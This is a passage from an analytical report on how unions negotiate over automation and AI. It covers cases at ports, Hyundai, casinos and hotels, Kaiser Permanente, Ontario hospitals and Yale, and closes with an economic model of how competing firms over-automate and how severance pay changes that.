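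Both findings can be true. Suppose a terminal uses 1,000 hours of labour to move 1,000 containers. It then automates, halves the labour per container and expands to 2,600 containers. Paid hours rise to 1,300, so the employer can report 30 percent more work. But moving those containers the old way would have taken 2,600 hours, so the union can report that half the work has gone.

Which figure matters depends on whether the extra cargo would have come without the machines. The employers point out that these ports have no land to expand onto and compete with others for cargo, so some of it might have gone elsewhere. The union can answer that ships bound for southern California have few good alternatives. The employers' comparison is also weakened because the automated terminals were newly rebuilt, and a new terminal would probably handle more containers than an old one even with people driving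 all the cranes. Building work may also have reduced the hours worked there in 2015, the year the study used as its baseline for growth.

### Hyundai and the humanoid robots

South Korea's largest carmaker, Hyundai Motor, belongs to a group that owns Boston Dynamics, the American developer of the humanoid robot Atlas. The group plans to start using Atlas in 2028 at its factory in the US state of Georgia, and then gradually at its other plants. Hyundai Motor's Korean union, which has about 40,000 members, responded in the 2026 wage talks by adding a new demand for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" to its usual claims (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). The union also wanted a later retirement age and a bonus worth 30 percent of the previous year's net profit.

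Management answered that it needed the robots to stay competitive. The company's operating profit had fallen by 30.8 percent in the first quarter after new American tariffs, and Chinese carmakers were gaining on it in electric vehicles. The cost of guaranteeing jobs regardless of what the robots could do was also much harder to estimate than the cost of a bonus.

In June more than 86 percent of the union's members voted to authorise a strike. The union stopped work 15 times between 13 July and 21 August, mostly for part of a shift. The last stoppage was its first full-day strike in ten years. The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August. Press reports of the dispute disagree on several points, but most of the discrepancies are easy to resolve.

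| | Figures reported | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the strikes | 60 hours; 120 hours | Two shifts each lost 60 hours |
| Lost sales | Over 1 trillion won; over 2.3 trillion won | The higher figure fits the estimate of 55,200 lost vehicles |
| Cash payment per worker | 12.5 million won; 12.7 million won | The lower figure comes from an early report |
| Union members | 400,000; 39,638 | The first has a zero too many |

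*Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) gives the smaller estimate of lost sales. Divided among 55,200 vehicles, it comes to about 18 million won ($13,000) each, which is too low a price for Hyundai's range. The larger estimate, which *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) attributes to industry sources, comes to about 42 million won ($30,000) each. This estimate measures lost sales rather than lost profit, and Hyundai may recover some of those sales by building the cars later.

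Hyundai raised monthly base pay by 100,000 won ($73), or 4.1 percent, and added a bonus of four months' pay, a cash payment and 15 shares. The two sides agreed that the retirement age would rise from 60 to as much as 65 if the law changes. The union got much less than it had asked for on robots. The company promised to share information about new technology and to respond to changes in the industry jointly with the union, and the union accepted that robotics and AI were essential to Hyundai's future. Reuters saw the text, and its report, published by AsiaOne as *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), describes the clause on AI and job security as an agreement to discuss employment when the company rolls out new businesses.

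Hyundai has also promised to hire 500 production workers, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. 홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*, reports this promise alongside the company's plans to rebuild one of its Korean plants and an assembly line, which will require it to move many people to other jobs.

Some Korean observers see the settlement as a trade in which the union gave way on how fast the factories change and the company gave way on job security (권 and 황, 2026, *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*). This reading explains why a company preparing for humanoid robots would promise to hire people for its assembly lines. But the published terms offer little job security. They do not ban layoffs or set a minimum size for the workforce, and 500 people are only about 1.3 percent of the union's membership. Hyundai could keep its promise while its workforce shrank steadily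 by attrition. If just 2 percent of 40,000 workers retired or left each year, it would lose 1,600 of them in two years, and the 500 hires would replace fewer than a third.

A higher retirement age could work against the union. It would keep older members in their jobs for up to five more years, but it would also slow attrition, the easiest way for Hyundai to make room for robots without dismissing anyone. The two demands make sense together only if the union can also get Hyundai to rule out layoffs.

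The members voted on 31 August, and 61.55 percent of the 31,166 who voted were in favour, according to The Korea Times' *Unionized workers at Hyundai Motor accept wage deal* (2026). *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) gives 19,183 votes for the deal, 11,914 against and 69 spoiled. Another 8,472 members did not vote, so 48.4 percent of the whole membership voted for the deal. The opponents may have cared more about pay than about robots, because the union had also failed to win a larger regular bonus, which the two sides put off until 2027.

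The union raised the subject early, two years before the first robot is due to start work, and it will negotiate again in 2027. But Atlas will start in Georgia, where the Korean union has no members. Hyundai can learn there how to run a factory with humanoid robots before it needs anyone's cooperation in Korea, and by then a strike may be less of a threat.

### Hotels and casinos

UNITE HERE, the main union of North American hotel and casino workers, set up a national technology programme in 2018. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology* explains the union's view that workers need a part in creating and introducing technology because it reflects the goals of the people who do so. Harrison (2026) adds in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* that technology can transform a hotel job as well as replace it.

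The union's Las Vegas branch, the Culinary Union, threatened to strike the big casinos in 2018 and won advance notice of new technology and retraining for affected workers. By the time those contracts expired in 2023, some resorts had mobile check-in, automated valet tickets and robot bartenders (Fortune, 2023), and workers wanted a say in whatever came next. The union settled with the largest companies that November, just before another strike deadline. The new contracts kept the advance notice and added severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service for workers who lose their jobs to technology.

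Severance on this scale helps members somewhat but is unlikely to slow a casino's automation. Suppose a robot bar could replace three bartenders who each cost $60,000 a year and have worked there for ten years. The casino would owe them a total of $60,000, which it would save in wages within four months. The telegraphers of the Chicago and North Western, by contrast, could collect up to three years' pay each.

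New York's hotel union negotiated stronger notice requirements in an industry-wide contract that runs from July 2026 to June 2034. Under the previous contract, employers could introduce new technology as they saw fit. According to the union's summary, *Enhanced job security*, they must now give 120 days' notice of new technology or AI and bargain with the union before making the change. The 120 days is a notice period, not a required period of negotiation. The union also won better pensions and paid leave, according to its magazine, Hotel Voice (2026).

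The notice period matches the one in Canada's federal labour law and is twice as long as Politico's. Its value will depend on what happens when the two sides cannot agree. Because the rule is not limited to a particular system, it should at least stay relevant for the eight years of the contract. The hotels accepted a risk they could not measure, since they may fall behind non-union hotels if bargaining regularly takes much longer than four months.

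### Kaiser Permanente brings workers into the discussion

In August 2025, Kaiser Permanente, an American non-profit health insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics, reached an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions. The Alliance represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees, including nurses, technicians and service staff. Kochan, Kelly and Minster followed the talks from inside for a Massachusetts Institute of Technology case study, *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026).

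Kochan had advised both sides before the talks began. In autumn 2024 he presented a scheme for involving workers in every stage of a technology, from defining the problem to helping those whose jobs change. He presented it first to the unions and then to a joint committee with management. He also suggested that they handle AI in a separate group, and they did. The researchers then became observers, although Kochan repeated his presentation during the talks at both sides' request. They sat in on the unions' private meetings but not on management's, and they agreed to show both sides a draft. Kochan and colleagues disclose all of this and are frank about the agreement's gaps, but they also call it a "landmark" even though Kochan had helped to design it.

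The separate group had 17 representatives from each side and met for more than 150 hours. It produced two structures. The first is a national task force of five union and five management members that deals with technology affecting at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. It hears about planned systems, discusses them, identifies training needs and makes recommendations, but it cannot approve or stop a system. Local unions keep any existing rights to notice and to bargaining over a system's effects.

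The second structure builds on Kaiser's "unit-based teams", in which workers, managers and often doctors meet to improve how their department works. Kaiser has run these teams since 2005 and now has more than 3,500. Under the AI agreement, the teams get training in how to suggest uses for new technology, and a shared database lets them see what other teams have tried. A ward clerk who knows which form wastes an hour a day could propose software to handle it. The negotiators did not settle who would sort thousands of such ideas and pass the best ones to the task force.

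Union representatives and managers argued longest over how early to involve workers. The union representatives wanted to take part from the "inception" of a project, when managers decide what problem they have and compare ways of solving it. They described tools that Kaiser had bought without first asking the people who would use them, and argued that this had caused the delays management complained about. Some managers thought workers could realistically join only once planning for installation began, by which time Kaiser would already have chosen the product. These managers cited confidential dealings with suppliers and the separate purchasing of systems by different parts of Kaiser. One manager also warned that a contract promising involvement at inception would produce endless grievances, because ideas and pilots start in so many places that nobody could prove when a project began.

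Union members also asked for a list of the AI tools Kaiser was using, and management replied that compiling one might not be feasible. Most technology clauses assume that the employer knows when it is introducing something new, but a large organisation that buys software in many places may not know.

The final text does little to settle the argument about inception. It promises to make employees' input part of a technology's life cycle, which "may include" identifying the problem. It also allows for human evaluation of an AI system's recommendations "as appropriate". Kaiser must tell a union about new AI for monitoring productivity or performance, but only "per local practice". Kochan and colleagues conclude that the statement of principles contains no clear, enforceable rules.

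The unions could accept a weak agreement on AI because they already had strong job protection. Soon after their partnership began in 1997, Kaiser and its unions negotiated protection against layoffs during restructuring or technological change, and that protection is still in force. It covered workers when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records. Kochan and colleagues think it explains why job losses came up only in passing. New York's typographers likewise stopped fighting computers in 1974, once they had jobs for life. A hospital union without such a guarantee would take a much bigger risk if it copied only the Kaiser task force.

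During the wider contract talks, the unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them, which represents nurses and other clinicians in southern California and Hawaii, struck for another four weeks early in 2026. In February Kaiser withdrew from national bargaining. The unions settled separately and accepted the raise Kaiser had offered in October, 21.5 percent over four years. The AI agreement survived as an attachment to each local contract, but the national task force now depends on a partnership, and the two sides have promised to discuss how to "reconstitute" it.

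Kochan and colleagues argue that traditional bargaining could not have produced this result. That is plausible for the unit teams, which need managers and workers to trust one another, but less convincing for the agreement as a whole, since New York's hotel workers won a firmer right to negotiate over new systems. Early discussion may still help workers more than a right to object later, if it changes what Kaiser buys. The agreement is too new for anyone to have measured that.

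### Public services in Ontario

Canadian public-sector unions are asking for firmer rules. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) covers two of them. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU), which has more than 200,000 members, is raising AI in almost every negotiation. It worries about job losses and employers using AI to watch people work. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), which has nearly 310,000 members in the province, wants to ban emotion and facial recognition, keep AI out of discipline and dismissal, and give workers a full explanation of any decision an AI system makes about them.

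CUPE advises its branches to review the whole contract and strengthen several older clauses over successive rounds of bargaining, because it does not think a single AI clause can protect its members. For example, it would extend the ban on contracting out to stop employers from giving members' work to an AI system. Sweden's union veto over outside contractors probably does not cover work given to AI. Employers can object that CUPE's clause would go much further than a ban on contracting out, which normally governs who does a job, not whether a public office can automate it.

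OPSEU, which represents 14,000 allied health and paramedical workers at 57 Ontario hospitals, asked for a contract clause requiring hospitals to give notice whenever they anticipated using AI. Ontario does not allow hospital staff to strike, so an arbitration board writes the contract when talks fail. On 17 August 2026 a three-member board led by Colin Johnston rejected the clause. It saw no need to change the contract's existing article on technological change, which it considered broad enough to cover AI.

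The refusal still helped the union somewhat, because a hospital that installs an AI system without notice will now find it harder to argue that AI is not a technological change. But the union wanted to be told while a hospital was still considering AI, and an article written for technological change may not entitle it to notice that early. The contract matters more in Ontario than it would elsewhere because the province has no equivalent of the federal law on notice. OPSEU can try again soon, since the contract expires on 31 March 2027.

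Ontario's arbitrators generally try to write the contract that the two sides would have reached if the workers could have gone on strike, so they look at what comparable workers have negotiated. They are also reluctant to add a new clause unless the union can show that the old one has failed. Hospital workers are therefore likely to win a clause requiring notice of AI only after unions that can strike have made such clauses common, or after a hospital has used the present wording to install a system that its staff should have been told about.

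## Where AI differs from earlier machines

Ontario's hospital arbitrators treated AI as one more technological change. Many unions disagree, arguing that AI improves too fast for contracts to keep up, arrives unnoticed, learns from the people it replaces and could keep an employer running through a strike. Each of these problems has precedents, some of them close. A clearer difference from the linotype or the shipping container is that most of the people whose work AI can do have no union.

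### Contracts that outlast the technology

Hollywood's current contracts last about four years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents doubled their success rate in seven months on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They completed 23 percent of these tasks in March and 46 percent in October. The rate can double only once more, since it cannot exceed 100 percent, but agents may then move on to longer tasks.

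Adoption usually lags behind what a technology can do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's researchers, who are unusually keen users, ran up bills of $23,000 a day. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. An employer that wants to remove a whole job has to wait until AI can do its hardest part, or give that part to someone else.

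An office can give a chatbot to every employee on the day it buys the subscription. Earlier machines took longer to introduce. Containers needed new ships, cranes and docks, and even the linotype took about fifteen years to spread through American printing. Unions still misjudged the pace. Pacific longshoremen gave up their pay guarantee in 1966 and signed a five-year contract, during which containers spread much faster than their leaders had expected.

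One response is to keep negotiating while the contract runs. The Communications Workers of America called in 2023 for unions to re-evaluate existing contracts as AI tools arrive, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Major Labor Unions Are Positioning on AI*. Several American universities have agreed to standing committees of union and management representatives. The American Association of University Professors' *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026) includes a memorandum from Miami University in Ohio, under which the two sides will work out a process for examining AI's effects on faculty. Brown University has promised its postdoctoral researchers that it will discuss AI policies affecting their working conditions at regular meetings until 2029.

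A committee has little power if the union cannot strike until the contract expires, as is usual in the United States. Kaiser Permanente's task force, for example, can recommend changes to a system but cannot stop one. The Miami agreement is somewhat stronger because the union can take violations to arbitration, but it only requires that AI be examined and does not limit its use. Canada's federal law gives unions more power, since they can sometimes reopen the contract over a new technology and then strike.

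Negotiators can also write rules that do not depend on what the technology can do. The American teachers' union AFT (2026) quotes a contract for library and museum staff at the University of Michigan that leaves the use of AI in their work to their professional judgement, a rule that will still apply as models improve. Yale University's 2022 contract with its clerical workers covers "software, systems, programs, applications", which plainly includes chatbots, although the two sides agreed on it months before ChatGPT came out.

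### Technology that nobody sees arrive

A longshoreman could watch a new crane going up, but AI can be harder to see. Twelve nurses at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, checked that records of patients' treatment were coded so that insurers would pay. They lost their jobs in July 2026 after the hospital gave their work to a contractor called Datavant. Montefiore's executives say they do not know exactly what technology Datavant uses.

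Earlier that year, Montefiore's nurses had struck for 41 days and won a clause requiring the hospital to meet their union if AI reduces staffing or undermines patient care. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) reports that the union filed its first grievance because the hospital gave 45 days' notice of the layoffs without holding such a meeting. Montefiore describes the tool as a "nonclinical program" that helps with paperwork. If the union cannot show that AI caused the layoffs, the clause may not apply. In the second grievance, the union alleges that managers are now doing work the contract reserves for union members. This is an ordinary jurisdiction claim and may be easier to prove.

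Monitoring software can be even harder to detect, because it can affect workers without anyone losing a job. According to the Miami Herald's *New York Times union sounds alarm on bosses' AI tactic*, the NewsGuild of New York filed two grievances and an unfair labour practice charge against The New York Times Company, accusing managers of using AI to monitor and evaluate technology staff without telling the union. Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms* reports that the company disputes this account.

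When News International secretly installed a typesetting system at Wapping in the 1980s, it also had to build a printing plant and recruit people to work there. A supplier can now add AI to a service that an employer already uses without the employer or its workers knowing. A contract clause that applies only to "AI" therefore gives the employer a reason not to ask its suppliers whether they use it. British Columbia's law avoids this problem because its duty to give notice applies whatever the cause of a change. A contract could do the same, and could also require the employer to find out what its contractors use.

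### Passive automation at Yale

Local 34-UNITE HERE, the clerical and technical workers' union at Yale, argues in *Artificial University* that AI has begun to shrink its membership without mass layoffs, through what it calls "passive automation." In this process, employers give more administrative work to AI and do not replace people who quit or retire.

In 2024 Yale committed to spending $150 million on AI over five years, and it introduced Clarity, a platform that gives staff access to several commercial models. Tamera Sternberger, who works in fundraising, used to spend weeks drafting and revising appeals to donors. Her managers now produce most of this text with AI, and she mainly organises events, moving equipment and setting up rooms. Dana Greene, an administrative assistant, told the union that her manager encouraged her to use Clarity for questions about travel rules before asking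 the manager. Some job advertisements now list experience with AI as a qualification. Yale maintains that using AI is voluntary.

*Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union, reports that union membership peaked at 4,112 in April 2025 and is now 3,933. That is a fall of 4.4 percent in about eighteen months, or about 3 percent a year. The American car workers' one-for-two rule would allow a similar fall of 2.5 percent a year at 5 percent turnover.

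The union's evidence does not show how much of this decline AI caused. In a March 2025 survey, when membership was still rising, 719 of 2,455 respondents (29 percent) said their departments used AI or automation, which could include much older software. Yale then paused hiring in the summer of 2025 as it prepared for a higher federal tax on its endowment, so budget cuts may explain many of the vacancies. The workers' accounts are good evidence that AI changed their tasks, but not of how many people Yale would have hired without AI.

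Local 34's 2022 contract gives the union only limited influence over such changes. Yale "will endeavor" to give 90 days' notice of technology that may displace staff or substantially change their jobs. Yale must negotiate over the effects if the union asks, but it may introduce the technology without an agreement, and the union can take only the effects to arbitration. The union has filed a grievance claiming it never received the required notice about Clarity. Yale could answer that it promised only to try to give notice, and that a voluntary tool does not change anyone's job.

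The same contract gives Yale a reason to rely on attrition, because its layoff protections make layoffs slow and expensive but add no costs when someone resigns. Someone facing a layoff receives 90 days' notice, help finding a similar job at the university and, if that fails, a place in a pool of people who do temporary assignments while they keep looking.

Earlier automation also shut out newcomers, and unions often asked for this. Pacific longshoremen and New York typographers accepted the loss of future jobs in exchange for money or security, and German factories with works councils hired fewer people when they introduced robots. But the longshoremen and typographers knew what they were giving up and demanded something in return. At Yale, the union received nothing for the jobs that went unfilled, and the remaining staff may have to take on the work. One member told a rally in October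 2026 that she was doing the work of three people.

AI may also reduce entry-level hiring in many occupations at once. A young man who could not get work on the docks in 1965 could look for a job in a growing industry, but someone who cannot find a first job in administration today may face the same problem in accounting or customer service. Columbia University's school of public affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026) finds that administrative and entry-level workers are both more exposed to automation and less protected by institutions. It also cites Berkeley research in which AI more often intensified or monitored entry-level work than eliminated it, so the loss of openings may still be modest.

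Glesby reported in *Yale labor unions push for AI protections* (2026) that Yale's unions were seeking AI protections in their next contract. To slow passive automation, the clerical union would have to bargain over vacancies as well as layoffs. It could, for instance, seek a rule requiring Yale to fill a minimum share of vacant positions.

### Workers who help to build their substitute

Recording musicians complained in the 1940s that they were making the machine that destroyed them. A few years later, General Electric developed machine tools that recorded a machinist's movements on tape and repeated them. Something similar happened to an anonymous fundraiser at Yale. The fundraiser's manager put them in touch with a group compiling advice on AI, which wanted to know how the fundraiser had automated tasks that people used to do by hand.

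Musicians could demand payment because record companies needed their particular performances and nearly all good players belonged to one union. Developers train language models on the writing of millions of people, most of whom have no union, and already have copies of much of it. If film writers withheld all their future scripts, a developer would lose only a small part of its training material. Even if developers paid $1 billion a year, 10 million writers sharing it equally would receive only $100 each.

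Workers have more leverage when an employer needs data that only they can provide, such as an actor's voice or a record of how experienced clerks handle unusual cases. The Michigan contract for library and museum staff, for example, forbids the university to reproduce an employee's voice or likeness with AI without written consent. Such a clause would be harder to write for office work, because emails and documents usually belong to the employer, and employees create them by doing their jobs.

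### Striking against software

Speaking to AFP about workers' ability to withhold labour, Aaron Novik, an organiser with a union of Amazon workers, asked, "What happens when that disappears?" (*US labor unions fight to contain AI disruption*, 2025). Telephone workers faced this problem long ago. When about 350,000 of them struck across the United States in April 1947, long-distance calls suffered because operators still connected them by hand, but in many cities customers could already dial local numbers themselves. In August 1983, about 675,000 workers struck the Bell System for 22 days. Automatic exchanges and managers kept most calls going, and customers mainly noticed delays in repairs, new connections and operator assistance.

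Newspaper owners also learned to publish through strikes. New York's *Daily News* did so in 1974, and Murdoch's papers did in 1986. In October 1975, the *Washington Post* missed only one day of publication after its press operators damaged the presses and walked out. The *Post* used other newspapers' plants and its own managers to print the paper. Machines helped in all these cases, but so did people who were willing to cross a picket line or had trained in advance.

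There is much less evidence on AI. According to New Labor Forum, during a 2024 graduate student strike at Boston University, a dean suggested in an email that professors might use tools like ChatGPT to give students feedback or lead discussions. The students' union objected that software could not begin to replace their teaching. The email shows that managers had thought of using AI this way, but not that it worked or that many professors tried it.

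*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Boston University case alongside union campaigns at Amazon and Starbucks. The researchers examined 142 documents and identified 19 instances in which digital technology helped an employer get around a strike or replace union labour. They disclose their own involvement in union organising, including at Boston University, and did not seek the employers' side. Their category of digital technology also covers more than AI. There still seems to be no well-documented case of AI keeping a large employer running through a long strike.

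Telephone strikes suggest that AI would weaken a strike gradually. For a few weeks, managers could probably supervise software that answers routine claims while difficult cases piled up, as repairs did in the 1983 telephone strike. As the software improved, the pile would grow more slowly and the union would have to stay out longer. Clauses that restrict AI during a strike, like the one film actors won for digital replicas, are therefore easier to win while employers still depend on the workers who want them.

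### Who has a union

American union membership is low almost everywhere that AI is spreading fastest. The table combines figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union membership rate 10.0 percent in 2025* (2026), another of the bureau's releases (2026), and Bloomberg Law's *BLS Data Show Union Membership Stable Despite Challenges* (2026).

| American workers, 2025 | Share in a union |
|---|---|
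| All employees | 10.0 percent |
| Public sector | 32.9 percent |
| Private sector | 5.9 percent |
| Education, training and library occupations | 32.5 percent |
| Protective services, such as police | 31.3 percent |
| Professional and business services | 2.1 percent |
| Finance | 1.5 percent |

Unions represented 16.5 million American workers in 2025, or 11.2 percent, according to EPI's *Union membership rose in 2025*. This total includes some workers who are covered by union contracts but have not joined.

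Researchers who estimate which jobs language models could affect usually rank clerical, financial, legal and software work near the top. Most people who do this work are in the industries at the bottom of the table. Police officers have strong unions, but AI can do relatively little of their work. Education is the main exception, because teachers and university staff spend much of their time working with language and are well organised. That may be why universities have produced so many AI agreements.

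Collective agreements cover roughly 60 percent of employees in the European Union. They cover nearly everyone in France, Italy and Austria, about half of workers in Germany and fewer than a fifth in Poland. Agnolin and Gonzalez Rostani found that in 15 European countries, people in occupations more exposed to machine learning were more likely to belong to a union but less satisfied with their jobs. Exposure to food-ordering platforms was associated with lower union membership. In a separate analysis of more than 40,000 Canadian contracts from 1993 to 2025, they found that unions were negotiating over training, safety, notice of job losses and joint control of technology.

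When American coal mines and docks mechanized, one union in each industry represented most of the workers. An insurance clerk in Ohio today is more like Lancashire's handloom weavers, who had no one to negotiate for them. Better technology clauses in union contracts will not help that clerk unless employers without unions adopt them too.

### A model of competing firms

Competition between employers may cause problems even where unions are strong. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competing firms automate more than is good for their own owners. A firm that replaces workers keeps all the wage savings, but when those workers spend less, most of the lost sales fall on its competitors.

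The model has *N* identical firms, and at first a worker does each task. The table defines the other symbols and gives example values, taken from one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations and scaled up to a wage of $100.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage for one task | $100 |
| c | Cost of having AI do it | $30 |
| s = w − c | Saving from automating it | $70 |
| α | Share of its tasks that a firm automates | |
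| k | How quickly tasks become harder to automate | $100 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that displaced workers recover, for example in new jobs | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales the industry loses per automated task | $35 |

A firm starts with its easiest tasks. Once it has automated a share α of them, getting AI to do the next one costs an extra kα. The firm also loses some sales, but because it has only 1/*N* of the market, its own loss is ℓ/*N*. It stops automating when the saving no longer exceeds these two costs:

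s = kα + ℓ/N, so α = (s − ℓ/N) / k.

If the owners of all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

s = kα + ℓ, so α = (s − ℓ) / k.

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the excess automation:

ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k.

A monopolist has no excess, because it bears the whole loss of sales itself. With very many firms, ℓ/*N* is almost zero, and the excess in the example approaches 35 percentage points.

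| | Share of tasks automated | Owners' gain per original task | Workers' lost income per original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners decide together | 35 percent | $6.13 | $24.50 |
| Seven competing firms | 65 percent | $1.63 | $45.50 |
| Very many competing firms | 70 percent | $0 | $49.00 |

In the model, when very many firms compete, they automate at twice the jointly best rate. Their owners end up no better off than if nobody had automated, while workers lose twice as much income as they would at the jointly best rate. No firm can escape by holding back, because it would forgo the savings and still lose sales when its competitors cut jobs. Leaving a vacancy unfilled has much the same effect as a layoff, because both reduce the wages the firm pays. In an extension of the model, AI that produces more than a worker increases the excess automation, because each firm also tries to take customers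 from the others.

### What severance changes

Suppose unions negotiate a payment σ for each job that AI replaces. The firm's saving falls to s − σ. The displaced workers spend part of the payment on the industry's products, so the loss of sales per job falls to ℓ − λσ. The excess becomes

(1 − 1/N)(ℓ − λσ) / k.

The next table applies this to very many firms that all pay the same severance.

| Severance per job | Share that firms automate | Share that owners would choose together | Excess |
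|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 70 percent | 35 percent | 35 points |
| $20 | 50 percent | 25 percent | 25 points |
| $35 | 35 percent | 17.5 percent | 17.5 points |
| $70 | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 points |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that severance reduces excess automation but eliminates it only if it fully replaces workers' lost income. In the example, full replacement costs $70, the firm's entire saving from automating, so no firm automates.

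This conclusion understates what severance can do, because it compares firms with owners who also have to pay the severance. With severance of $35 per task, firms automate 35 percent of tasks, the same share that owners would have chosen together without severance. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax on automation, but it would also have to be $35 per task to achieve this. If AI would save ten years of a worker's wages before severance, $35 for every $100 saved amounts to three and a half years' pay, slightly more than the telegraphers of the Chicago and North Western could collect after 1962.

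The larger difficulty is getting every firm to pay. If only one of seven firms agrees to $20 in severance, that firm automates 46 percent of its tasks instead of 65 percent, but the industry average falls only to 62 percent. The firm's union has no reason to ask for more on behalf of other companies, whose owners bear most of the remaining loss and take no part in the bargaining. Payments for training data have the same limitation when a firm makes them only to its own workers.

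### Would industry-wide agreements do better?

If *M* of the *N* firms set their automation together, each of them automates a share (s − Mℓ/N) / k of its tasks. When five of seven firms join the agreement, those five automate 45 percent of their tasks and the other two automate 65 percent. An agreement removes all of the excess automation only if it includes every firm.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that such an agreement could last, because each firm would profit by breaking it and competitors cannot see how much a firm has automated. They extend this objection to collective bargaining, but it applies mainly to voluntary promises between companies. A union contract is legally binding, and union members can see what happens inside the firms where they work. The coal operators' royalty and the Pacific dock employers' fund lasted for years because a union could enforce them against nearly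 every employer at once. Neither limited how much employers could automate, but an industry-wide severance payment would not need to either.

But companies outside the agreement would have an advantage, and many AI services can come from abroad. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1965 antitrust ruling could also be an obstacle. France and Italy, where agreements cover almost all workers, are better placed to try this than the United States.

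A more basic doubt concerns the model's assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products, which is reasonable only if the "industry" is a large part of the economy. Insurance clerks might spend 1 percent of their income on insurance. With λ at 0.01, ℓ falls from $35 to 70 cents, and the excess is less than one percentage point. An agreement covering every insurer would correct only that excess, because the clerks' lost spending would mostly hurt shops, landlords and carmakers.

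The result also depends on other assumptions. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half, seven firms would still automate 61 percent of tasks, down from 65 percent. Prices matter more, because the firms produce as much as before and sell it for less. This hurts owners and helps customers, but the model's measure of welfare leaves out the customers' gain. A government or central bank could also respond to weak demand. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little.

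Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced enough people to test their theory. The clearest evidence for it would be falling profits in a competitive industry during mass layoffs. Their model also covers only one period, so it can show how far firms automate but not how fast.

If lost spending turns out to be a serious problem, an agreement would have to cover most of the economy to address it. The national federations of employers and unions in Norway or Sweden could negotiate a common severance payment that accounted for much more of the damage than a single-industry agreement would. A tax would also reach employers without unions, who make up most of those adopting AI in the United States.
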